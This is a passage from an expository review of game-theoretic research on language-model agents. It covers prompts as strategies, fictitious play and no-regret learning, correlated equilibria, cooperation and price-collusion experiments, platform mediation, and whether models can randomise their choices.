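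In repeated matches of Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, AlphaEvolve's programs won 49 points on average against three test opponents and lost 4 points to the strongest. A strategy computed by a variant of CFR won 40 and lost none. The programs won more because they learned during the match how often the opponent folded and adjusted their bluffing accordingly.

Programs also reduce the number of model calls needed to fill in the payoff table. The language model in the last row of the rock-paper-scissors table needs 1,000 calls per match, so 2,500 matches between two prompted models would take 5 million calls. If the model writes a program instead, the matches themselves need no calls. However, a short program cannot easily negotiate in ordinary language.

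*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to a search over prompts. Its strategies are written policies, such as advice on how to bid, which a separate model follows when it plays. In each of four rounds, a language model summarises the opponent's past policies and writes a response to the summary. At the end, it merges each player's policies into a single policy.

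Shen and colleagues tested the policies in 13 games and negotiations, both in a tournament and against an attacker that rewrote its own policy ten times to exploit them:

| Method (all with the same model) | Average payoff in the tournament | Lowest payoff against the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reasoning explicitly about the other players | 0.527 | 0.369 |
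| Responding only to the latest policy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Fictitious play made the policies noticeably harder to exploit but barely improved their tournament results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it did much worse than responding to the latest policy, which quickly led to constant defection. The classical convergence results do not apply because a merged policy differs from the average that classical fictitious play uses. The average of "always play rock" and "always play paper" is to pick one of them at random, while a summary of the two might recommend something else. Shen and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open problem.

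### Learning while playing

Players who meet repeatedly can learn from real games instead of simulations. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the gap between a player's average payoff and that of the best single prompt in hindsight shrinks towards zero. One common algorithm gives each prompt a weight that grows exponentially with its total past payoff and picks prompts with probability proportional to their weights.

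With *N* prompts and *T* rounds, the average regret is at most of order √((ln *N*)/*T*). For payoffs between −1 and 1, a standard form of the bound is √(2(ln *N*)/*T*). Over 1,000 rounds, this is 0.068 for 10 prompts and 0.118 for 1,000 prompts, so having 100 times as many prompts raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.7.

That bound assumes that the player learns after each round what every prompt would have earned. This is realistic in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows its prompts' action distributions can calculate their expected payoffs from the opponent's move. In a negotiation, the player sees only the result of the prompt it used. The bound then grows roughly with the square root of *N* instead of the square root of ln *N*, and 1,000 prompts are far too many for 1,000 rounds.

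An agent can also have low regret and still earn low payoffs, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. An agent that always defects against tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 in nearly every round, yet it has no regret, since cooperating against those same moves would have earned it less. Always cooperating would earn it 3 per round but give it a regret of 2 per round, since defecting against the opponent's cooperative moves would have earned it 5. A language-model agent that reads the record of earlier rounds may react as tit for tat does.

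### What no-regret learning leads to

When every player uses a no-regret algorithm, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These build on Robert Aumann's idea of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player its own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing its recommendation.

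In the game of chicken, suppose a driver who dares gets 7 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 2. If both swerve, each gets 6, and if both dare, each gets 0. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only the first driver dares, only the second dares, or both swerve. A driver told to dare knows the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and swerving earns 6. For a driver told to swerve, the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. In the Nash equilibrium where the drivers randomise separately, each dares a third of the time and averages about 4.67.

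In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and their only alternative is to use one fixed strategy throughout. This condition is weaker than that of a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the six outcomes without a tie, each with equal probability. Obeying earns 0 on average, and so does any fixed move, because the opponent plays each move a third of the time. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors and would average 0.5 by playing scissors instead.

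Repeated play doesn't require a mediator, because both players react to the same history, which correlates their choices. In two-player zero-sum games this correlation hardly matters, since the players' overall frequencies still form a Nash equilibrium, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. In other games, the result may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues describe their fruit-trading solutions as coarse correlated equilibria, so these may also be far from any Nash equilibrium.

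### Agents that forecast their opponents

A player might not need to compute an equilibrium if the agents find one themselves. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents can do this in infinitely repeated games under certain conditions. Each agent assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round. It then samples one strategy according to these probabilities and chooses the best long-term plan against it.

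An agent that samples a single guess loses some payoff while it is unsure. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss relative to the best plan is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. If the agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, that bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The bound falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

The main theorem concludes that, with probability 1, the agents' play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. It relies on several assumptions:

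- each agent considers only finitely many opposing strategies, and the true one is among them;
- the history of play eventually rules out every strategy that would call for a different response;
- each agent actually carries out the plan it selects;
- the underlying game belongs to a class that leaves out rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

The first assumption is hard to meet when the opponent is another language model, because its strategy may not match anything on a short list. The last assumption excludes the games in which randomising matters most. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and a repeated game can have many, from constant defection to lasting cooperation.

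Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, a game of price promotions between two sellers, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a sale in which the seller chooses the quality. Two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. In one condition, they chose moves directly, with their usual reasoning switched off. In another, they predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. In the full procedure, each copy picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and software simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

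The first test checked whether late play matched any equilibrium that Kang had identified. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the sale. The test was lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted, so two copies that made the same move always passed.

In the second test, the prompt described a particular cooperative plan and included an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. Agents using the full procedure followed that plan in 99.5% to 100% of late rounds, while agents using the other two methods never did. When the agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, those using the full procedure followed the plan in 73% to 79% of late rounds, and the others in 0% to 15%.

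Planning ahead clearly helped the agents sustain cooperation, but much of the planning happened outside the language model. The software compared the plans, the experimenter supplied the list of strategies, and the prompt specified the target equilibrium. A reasoning equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by switching methods while its opponent keeps the old one. The results do not show whether this holds, because both copies always used the same method.

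### Do players need more prompts to reach classical play?

Zhu claims that players must expand their mindsets, the sets of prompts they choose from, to reach the classical equilibrium. This is true only if some player's equilibrium distribution over actions lies outside the convex hull of the distributions its prompts produce. In matching pennies, a no-regret learner with prompts A80 and A30, which show heads 80% and 30% of the time, ends up showing heads half the time overall without any new prompt.

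If A has only A80 and A60, it needs a new prompt. One that leads to heads half the time would work, but so would any that leads to heads less often, since A can mix it with A80.

Zhu suggests that agents could find new prompts through neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, but gives no algorithm. PSRO is more concrete. It adds a prompt that earns more against current play, so its additions tend to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's existing prompts. But reaching classical play may not be desirable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma where no prompt could push cooperation below 40%, PSRO would add a prompt for constant defection as soon as its oracle found one, and both players would end up worse off.

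### Does a shared model coordinate its users?

Zhu also proposes a version of correlated equilibrium for prompts, because players who use the same model are "inherently aligned", which introduces "a natural form of correlation". Sharing a model does make players similar, so if the model favours heads, both will tend to show heads. But correlated equilibrium requires one player's draw to carry information about the other's, and independent samples from one model do not provide this.

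Suppose both drivers in the game of chicken use a model that dares a third of the time. They will crash in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of their games, just as they would with two different models that each dared a third of the time. The mediator's drivers never crash, because one always swerves when the other dares. To coordinate like this, the players need a common random signal, such as a number that a trusted service draws and inserts into both prompts. The players can then instruct one agent to dare on even numbers and the other to dare on odd ones.

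A shared model can supply such a signal by accident if its behaviour changes without notice. Suppose the provider switches at random between a version that shows heads 90% of the time and one that shows heads 10% of the time, and both players in matching pennies always get the same version. Each player shows heads half the time overall, which looks like classical equilibrium play. But the coins match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so A wins 0.64 per game on average. D could reduce this to 0 by moving to another provider whose model shows heads half the time.

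## What equilibria appear when the strategies are real prompts and models?

Several research groups have estimated payoff tables by running language models against one another. The players choose a prompt, a model, or a prompt together with a record of past play for the model to read, depending on the study. The equilibria include stable cooperation, stable aggression and prices that stay high.

### Aggressive and cooperative prompts

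Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied a choice between prompts. They prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned them into computer programs. A player chooses only the attitude and gets one of its 25 programs at random in each match.

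The payoffs for a single round are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before. With GPT-4o and a prompt that simply described the game, the row player earned these averages per round:

| | Opponent cooperative | Opponent neutral | Opponent aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

If both players use the aggressive prompt, neither gains by switching, because the other two prompts earn only 1.55 against it. If both use the cooperative prompt, a player who switched to aggression would outscore its opponent by 2.09 to 1.55 but earn less than the 3.00 it gets by cooperating. Both pairs are therefore equilibria, and so is a pair of neutral prompts. The aggressive programs usually defect in the first round, while the others usually start by cooperating and then roughly follow tit for tat.

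The equilibrium a large population reaches depends on its initial mix of prompts. Suppose players use only the aggressive and cooperative prompts, and a share *c* use the cooperative one. An aggressive player earns 1.81(1 − *c*) + 2.09*c* on average, and a cooperative player earns 1.55(1 − *c*) + 3.00*c*. These payoffs are equal when *c* = 0.26/1.17, or about 22%. If players copy whichever prompt earns more, cooperation spreads from any share above 22% and dies out below it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet the threshold is only about 9%, because its aggressive programs do badly against all programs, including each other.

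Two other prompt styles remove the aggressive equilibrium. In one, the model criticises its first draft and rewrites it. In the other, the model plans for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, before adapting its plan to the game. With either style and either model, the cooperative prompt earns more than the aggressive one, whichever prompt the opponent uses.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a shorter report on GPT-4o by Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), self-criticism raises an aggressive player's payoff against a cooperative one from 2.09 to 2.57, but it raises the cooperative player's payoff much more, from 1.55 to 2.53. Willis, Du and Leibo see the aggressive player's gain as a danger. However, the revised programs earn more because they cooperate more often, so they are hardly better at exploiting anyone.

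The equilibria hold only among the three prompts on the list. For example, the best response to tit for tat defects in the last round, so a prompt that produced this program could break the cooperative equilibrium, though the gain would be only 2 points per match. The tables also cover only matches between programs written in the same prompt style, so they do not show whether a player would gain by changing style. The model's refusals also limit which prompts can be on the list. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the realistic situations, in which academics could share or hide their findings, so the researchers replaced the academics with commercial engineers.

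### Small populations and accidental moves

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players. In each step, every player plays every other. The simulation then copies one player, favouring those with high total payoffs, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. A run ends when only one attitude is left.

The 22% threshold does not apply to such a small population, because nobody plays against themselves. In one set of runs, eight players start out aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral, so an aggressive player meets seven aggressive opponents and a cooperative player meets eight. With the plain prompt and GPT-4o, both earn about 1.94 per round, even though a third of the population is not aggressive. Aggression takes over in 66% of 100 runs, close to the 67% that chance alone would produce given its starting share.

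In other runs, each move had a 10% chance of accidentally switching to its opposite. With these errors, aggression was never the best choice for either model or any prompt style, yet it took over more often in most of the simulations. Willis and colleagues suggest that this happens because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from a mistake and so may not retaliate.

The payoffs support a related explanation. This table shows how much more a cooperative player earns per round than an aggressive one at the start of the runs with eight aggressive players, calculated from the published GPT-4o payoffs:

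| Prompt style | Accidental moves | Lead of a cooperative player | Runs in which aggression took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | None | 0.00 | 66% |
| Realistic situation | 10% | 0.12 | 60% |
| Self-criticism | 10% | 0.15 | 63% |
| Plain | 10% | 0.18 | 59% |
| Self-criticism | None | 0.31 | 49% |
| Realistic situation | None | 0.40 | 35% |

With the two more elaborate styles, accidental moves shrink the lead of cooperative players, and in a population of 12, chance often overturns a small lead. The smaller the lead, the more often aggression takes over, apart from one small reversal well within the margin of error for 100 runs. With GPT-4o, aggression never wins more often than its starting share would predict, so accidents reduce its disadvantage but don't make it a good choice. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism and accidental moves, aggression took over in 37% of the runs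 that started with equal numbers of each attitude. That is slightly above its starting share of 33%, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Prompts that keep prices high

Companies that let algorithms set their prices may charge more than competition would allow, even if nobody agrees to it. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models could collude in this way without being instructed to, and that small, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt could raise prices. Their finding leaves open whether companies that choose their prompts strategically would pick prompts that lead to high prices.

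Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat that choice as a game. Two companies sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to produce, and they set prices every round. Each earns 0.22 per round at competitive prices and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price.

A company's strategy is two pieces of text in the prompt. The first is advice, which may warn that the competitor could learn to exploit the company, suggest predicting the competitor's strategy and responding to it, or be left out. The second is a record of earlier play against some opponent, such as a copy of the same model or tit for tat. The company chooses this record, so it is part of the prompt, whereas in Zhu's game it would be information that the player has observed.

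Luo and colleagues tried two OpenAI models, but GPT-5 nano almost always went straight to the competitive price. They therefore built the game from six strategies for GPT-5 mini. Each pair of strategies played 40 matches of 50 rounds, with four possible prices. These are the row company's average profits for three of the six:

| | Responsive | Trained | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive: advice to predict and respond, record of play against tit for tat | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
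| Trained: no advice, record of play against an algorithm that had learned to collude | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Plain: no advice, no record | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Luo and colleagues report that both the responsive and the trained strategy appear in pure equilibria. In the published payoffs, each is the best reply to the other, so in equilibrium one company uses the responsive strategy and its competitor uses the trained one. Each company earns 0.31, which is 75% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

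After 40 matches, the difference between 0.30 and 0.31 is too small to show which of the two strategies is the better reply to the trained one. Against an opponent that keeps prices high, both earn clearly more than the plain strategy does. But to two decimals, no strategy earns more than 0.23 against the plain one, so two companies that both use the plain prompt may have no reason to switch either. Collusion would then be one of several equilibria.

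The plain prompt resembles the one Fish and colleagues used, yet it mostly led to competitive prices unless play started at high prices. Luo and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment because the older models were no longer available. Unusually, the responsive strategy could end a price war. Against some opponents it kept trying higher prices until they followed, while the trained strategy quickly returned to competitive prices after a price cut.

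### Unequal costs and other pricing algorithms

Luo and colleagues tested unequal costs only with Q-learning, an older method that doesn't use language. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is after each combination of last round's prices. The companies chose among policies from earlier training, which differed in how readily they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation. They also chose how fast the policy would adapt to a new opponent.

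When both companies had a cost of 1, collusion was again an equilibrium. After 10,000 rounds, one equilibrium brought profits about 70% of the way to the monopoly level. Another, in which the companies mixed between policies, brought them about 50% of the way. If the companies changed prices every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds would take about three months.

When one company's cost fell to 0.8, collusion largely disappeared. The lower-cost company gained more from undercutting its competitor, so it chose policies that had learned to collude very little. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had earlier found strong collusion between Q-learning algorithms with even more unequal costs, but in their simulations both companies used the same settings. Letting each company choose its own policy seems to explain the different results. Language models might respond to unequal costs in the same way, but both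 companies had the same cost in the experiments with GPT-5 mini.

Luo and colleagues also show that an equilibrium can depend heavily on which strategies are available. They tested a third learning method, UCB, which favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When companies could choose only UCB strategies, they colluded even more than with Q-learning ones. The researchers then added a single Q-learning strategy with random starting values. Most trained Q-learning strategies can exploit this one, but it made up 48% of the new equilibrium mixture because the UCB strategies were so easy to exploit.

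### Choosing a model to negotiate

In studies of bargaining, the main strategic choice is usually which model to use. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The strategies were nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple fixed rules. At the equilibria of the estimated payoff table, they looked at how much an agent lost by not playing the equilibrium strategy, how much the two sides earned together, and whether either side would have preferred the other's share.

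OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of joint payoff and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Smithline and colleagues also added strategic guidance to the prompt in steps and found that more guidance led to fewer blatant mistakes. The added guidance makes a prompt more useful against a given opponent, but this result does not determine which prompts would be played in equilibrium when the opponent can also change its prompt.

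*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiations between over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or set a shared budget. More capable models increased the joint payoff but also extracted more from weaker opponents, so upgrading one side's model can leave the other side worse off. Giving a model more reasoning tokens did not reliably improve its results, so a player who pays for longer reasoning may gain nothing.

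### Rules that make cooperation pay

Choosing models for their payoffs does not always lead to more selfish play. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the strategic choice is again a model. The six options were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played four games in which everyone benefits from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect: the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game of trust. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

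In single games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players met new opponents but saw a record of those opponents' past actions. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how the other two changes work.

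A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who hands over their move, following a plan that everyone knows. Suppose it cooperates if both players hand over their moves and defects if only one does. If both hand over their moves, each gets 2. A player who instead kept control and defected would get only 1, because the mediator would defect for the other player.

A contract makes payments depend on the players' moves. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then keeps 1 of its 3 points and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In the experiment, the agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

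The researchers first averaged the payoffs over all pairings of the six models. They then simulated a population in which models with above-average payoffs became more common. On this scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Rules | All six models equally common | After successful models have spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
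| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models eliminated the little cooperation there was in the single game, but under the other rules it eliminated the models that failed to cooperate when doing so was beneficial. GPT-4o did worst overall, although it had been among the best negotiators in Smithline and colleagues' comparison. So a model's value to a player depends on the game and on the other models available.

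Reputation was less effective, averaging 0.32. The average fell to 0.23 when the agents could also see how their opponents' earlier partners had behaved, even though this information should help them tell a justified punishment from a selfish defection. Tewolde and colleagues did not simulate the spread of successful models under reputation.

Kindness towards weaker models could lower a model's own payoff. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of only 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", a problem that mostly faded once the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

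Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts and enough repetition all make cooperation possible in equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. Their simulations started with all six models equally common. A population that started with more defectors might reach a different outcome, as the populations of aggressive prompts did.

### Steering the choice of agents

The rules in *CoopEval* apply after players have chosen their agents, and change how those agents play. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when players choose their agents. In their general setup, a player's strategy can combine a model, a prompt, tools and further training, and the player's payoff is net of the agent's cost.

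Their first example is an invented negotiation in which A and D each choose an expensive or a cheap model. D can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. A's payoff comes first:

| | A: expensive | A: cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| D: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| D: expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| D: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

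The cheap model is always better for A, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for D. In the only equilibrium, each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models, and the total rises to 8.47. A gains 0.72 and D loses 0.05.

D uses the tool mainly to take value from A. With two cheap models, the tool raises the value of the deal from 10 to about 10.24 but costs D 0.91, so the total payoff falls by 0.67. D still gains 0.05 because its share of the deal rises from 45% to about 53%.

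A wider ban would avoid making D worse off. If the platform also banned cheap models, A would get 3.91 and D 4.23, both more than in the original equilibrium. But A would gain only 0.01, and the total would be 8.14, compared with 8.47 under the narrower ban.

A platform can also use payments. In another example, two players choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both choose language, A gets 5 and D gets 3. If both choose the fixed format, A gets 3 and D gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The platform can promise a bonus of 8 to any player who chooses language while the other chooses the fixed format. Each player then does best by choosing language, whatever the other does. Since both choose it, the platform never has to pay, although the players must believe it would.

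That solution favours A. It would be fairer for the platform to toss a coin and recommend the same format to both players, which gives each an average of 4. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, because using a different format from the other player would lose 2. This is a correlated equilibrium of the kind described earlier, with the platform as the mediator.

### A bargaining game with 13 models

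Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their proposal to data from GLEE, a benchmark by Eilam Shapira and colleagues in which real language models play economic games such as bargaining. Two players each choose one of 13 models, but not the prompt, and their agents take turns making offers. The payoffs are averages over many versions of the game, which differ in features such as the number of rounds and what each side knows.

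Without intervention, the only equilibrium has Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the first offer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the other side. The players earn 0.047 and 0.026, for a total of about 0.073. Madmon and Tennenholtz compare this with two interventions:

| Intervention | Change in total payoff |
| --- | --- |
| The platform offers only Gemini models, without Gemini 1.5 Flash | +11% |
| The platform recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers to players who follow the advice | +30% before the cost of the vouchers |

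The restriction works only if the platform picks the right list. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays available, it is also an equilibrium for both players to use it, and their total payoff in that equilibrium is lower than with no restriction. A platform that limited its customers to one company's models could therefore lower their total payoff.

In the voucher scheme, the platform randomly draws one of five pairs of models and recommends one model to each player. One pair comes up 65% of the time and another 26%. Players receive vouchers only if both follow the advice. The total payoff rises to 0.0952, but the vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, so the net gain is about 20% instead of 30%.

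The scheme pays players the minimum needed to make them follow the advice. A small error in the payoff table could therefore lead them to ignore the advice, so a platform would need to pay somewhat more to be safe. It would also have to re-estimate the table whenever a new model came out. Newer models have since overtaken all those named in these equilibria.

### Objections to mediation

One objection to intervention is that markets may correct themselves as players learn, and that intervening could discourage useful experiments. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some interactions need no mediator and that a badly designed one can make matters worse. They call for methods to identify when a mediator would help. In the tool example, further learning would not solve the problem, because using the tool is D's best choice whatever A does. Only a new option or a change in costs would alter the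 outcome.

A ban may remove legitimate tools or encourage players to get around it. Madmon and Tennenholtz regard payments as more flexible, because they leave every option available, but someone has to collect and distribute the money. A platform that already charges for each use of a model could do this by adjusting its prices, but there is no such platform when players run open models on their own computers.

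Mediation can also make some players worse off, as the tool ban does to D. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that no player loses, or giving extra weight to large individual losses. In their example, A could transfer 0.10 of its 0.72 gain to D, and both would be better off than without the ban.

People outside the game may lose as well. Madmon and Tennenholtz mention the makers of tools and models that a mediator discourages, and propose including them in the model as players. This matters in the pricing game, where a mediator that maximised the two companies' total profit would recommend the prompts that keep prices high, and the companies would follow its advice. The mediator would have a reason to steer the companies towards competition only if it also counted the customers' losses.

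## Do prompts control behaviour reliably enough for the theory to hold?

Zhu's definition treats the step from prompt to behaviour as a fixed function that the player knows. Using it to predict what real players will do takes four assumptions:

- the same prompt keeps producing the same action distribution;
- the player knows what that distribution is;
- the available prompts can change behaviour enough to matter;
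- the model can randomise, or the player can do it some other way.

Each assumption fails for some models and games. The failure to randomise is the easiest to repair, and sensitivity to wording is the hardest.

### Can language models randomise?

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster tests whether models can find the right odds and whether they can act on odds they are given. The test of finding odds is a version of matching pennies with one large prize. With a base prize of $10 and a large prize of eight times that, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

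| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

The column player earns the same from both actions only if the row player plays top half the time. The row player earns the same from both only if the column player plays left one time in eight. If the large prize is smaller, the column player should play left more often, but the row player should still play top half the time.

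Six models took part: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open models Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When they reasoned before answering and the large prize was eight times the base, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. An opponent who expects this will always play right. If the row player chooses top 98% of the time, this opponent averages $19.80 instead of the equilibrium $15, and the row player averages $10.20 instead of $18.75.

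To test whether the models could act on given odds, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told them to choose a letter with a stated probability, such as one quarter. Whenever the odds were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made some models worse at this. For example, the frequencies of Qwen's choices differed from the stated odds by an average of 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first.

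A higher temperature made the open models' immediate answers more varied, but pushed them towards an even split whatever the right odds were. In the game with the largest prize, the equilibrium was to play left 12.5% of the time, but Gemma played it 28% of the time at the lowest temperature and 32% at the highest usable one. Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem either. When told to mix equally, five of the six came close to an even split, but they switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, so an opponent could usually predict the next choice from the last one.

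### Deciding to use a random number

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. This table gives the average gap between the models' choices and the correct odds, in percentage points. The last column covers games where the large prize was four or eight times the base.

| Model | Stated odds, no tool | Stated odds, with tool | Game, no tool | Game, with tool | Used the tool in the game |
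| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 7% |

Even perfect randomising would leave gaps of 1 to 2.5 points because the samples are finite, so the tool lets every model follow stated odds. In the game, a model also has to decide to use the tool. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the large prize was twice the base, which makes the two actions equally attractive, but almost stopped using it when one action offered a much bigger prize. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them, but the gain against Haiku and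 Luna was indistinguishable from zero.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to generate randomness. In its game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one per round for seven rounds, using each horse once. The player with the faster horse scores a point. Against an opponent who picks at random from the remaining horses, every racing order has the same expected score, so random picking by both players is an equilibrium. Before each round, the program drew one of each model's remaining horses at random, and the model could race that horse or choose another.

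When the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, the stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) often accepted the random horse when playing one another. Against weaker models, they chose for themselves and exploited their opponents' habits. GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro mostly ignored the random horse whatever the prompt. So a prompt can make some models randomise but not others. The evidence is rough, since each pair played only ten tournaments per prompt. Yang also measures randomising by how often a model accepts the suggested horse, so a model that randomised in some other way would look deterministic.

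### Randomising outside the model

Drawing the prompt at random, as in the earlier examples, avoids this problem, and a rigid model makes it easier. In Foster's test, Haiku and Gemini always chose the letter to which the instructions gave a probability of 99%. A column player could therefore roll an eight-sided die and send a prompt that favours left if the die shows a one, or a prompt that favours right otherwise. If the model responds as it did in the test, it plays left with probability one in eight. However, the test had no prizes, and a model might not follow the same instruction when the other action looks more profitable.

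The outside device is enough only if the prompts cover the necessary range. When a letter's stated odds were 99%, Nemotron chose it only about 89% of the time if it answered immediately. By mixing two such prompts, a player can set the probability of left anywhere between 11% and 89%. This range includes the 12.5% needed in the game above, but not the 10% needed if the large prize were ten times the base.

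The player must also calculate the odds, which requires knowing the opponent's payoffs, and must keep the result of the draw secret. If the player draws only once at the start of a repeated game, the opponent may work out from the early moves which prompt the agent has. To prevent this, the player has to draw again before every move, or give the agent both the odds and a randomising tool.

### How far can a prompt move behaviour?

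The step-by-step instruction that turned Llama-3-70B from constant cooperation to defection had a weaker effect on other models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested a prompt that told the model to reason privately before answering. These are the average distances from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, where 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation:

| Model | One-word answer | Step by step | Private reasoning |
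| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

For the three larger models, prompts clearly have a useful range, but some prompts work unreliably. With private reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's distance averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.94 between runs. This means that most runs ended near one extreme or the other, so a player who knew the average would still not know what to expect from the next match.

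To find out why the larger models cooperate, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which turns a model's calculations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, defection is more probable than cooperation in the early and middle layers. The probability of cooperation then climbs to 95% near the end and falls to 39% at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B it peaks at 97% and ends at 82%, and in Qwen2.5-72B it peaks at 97% and ends at 59%.

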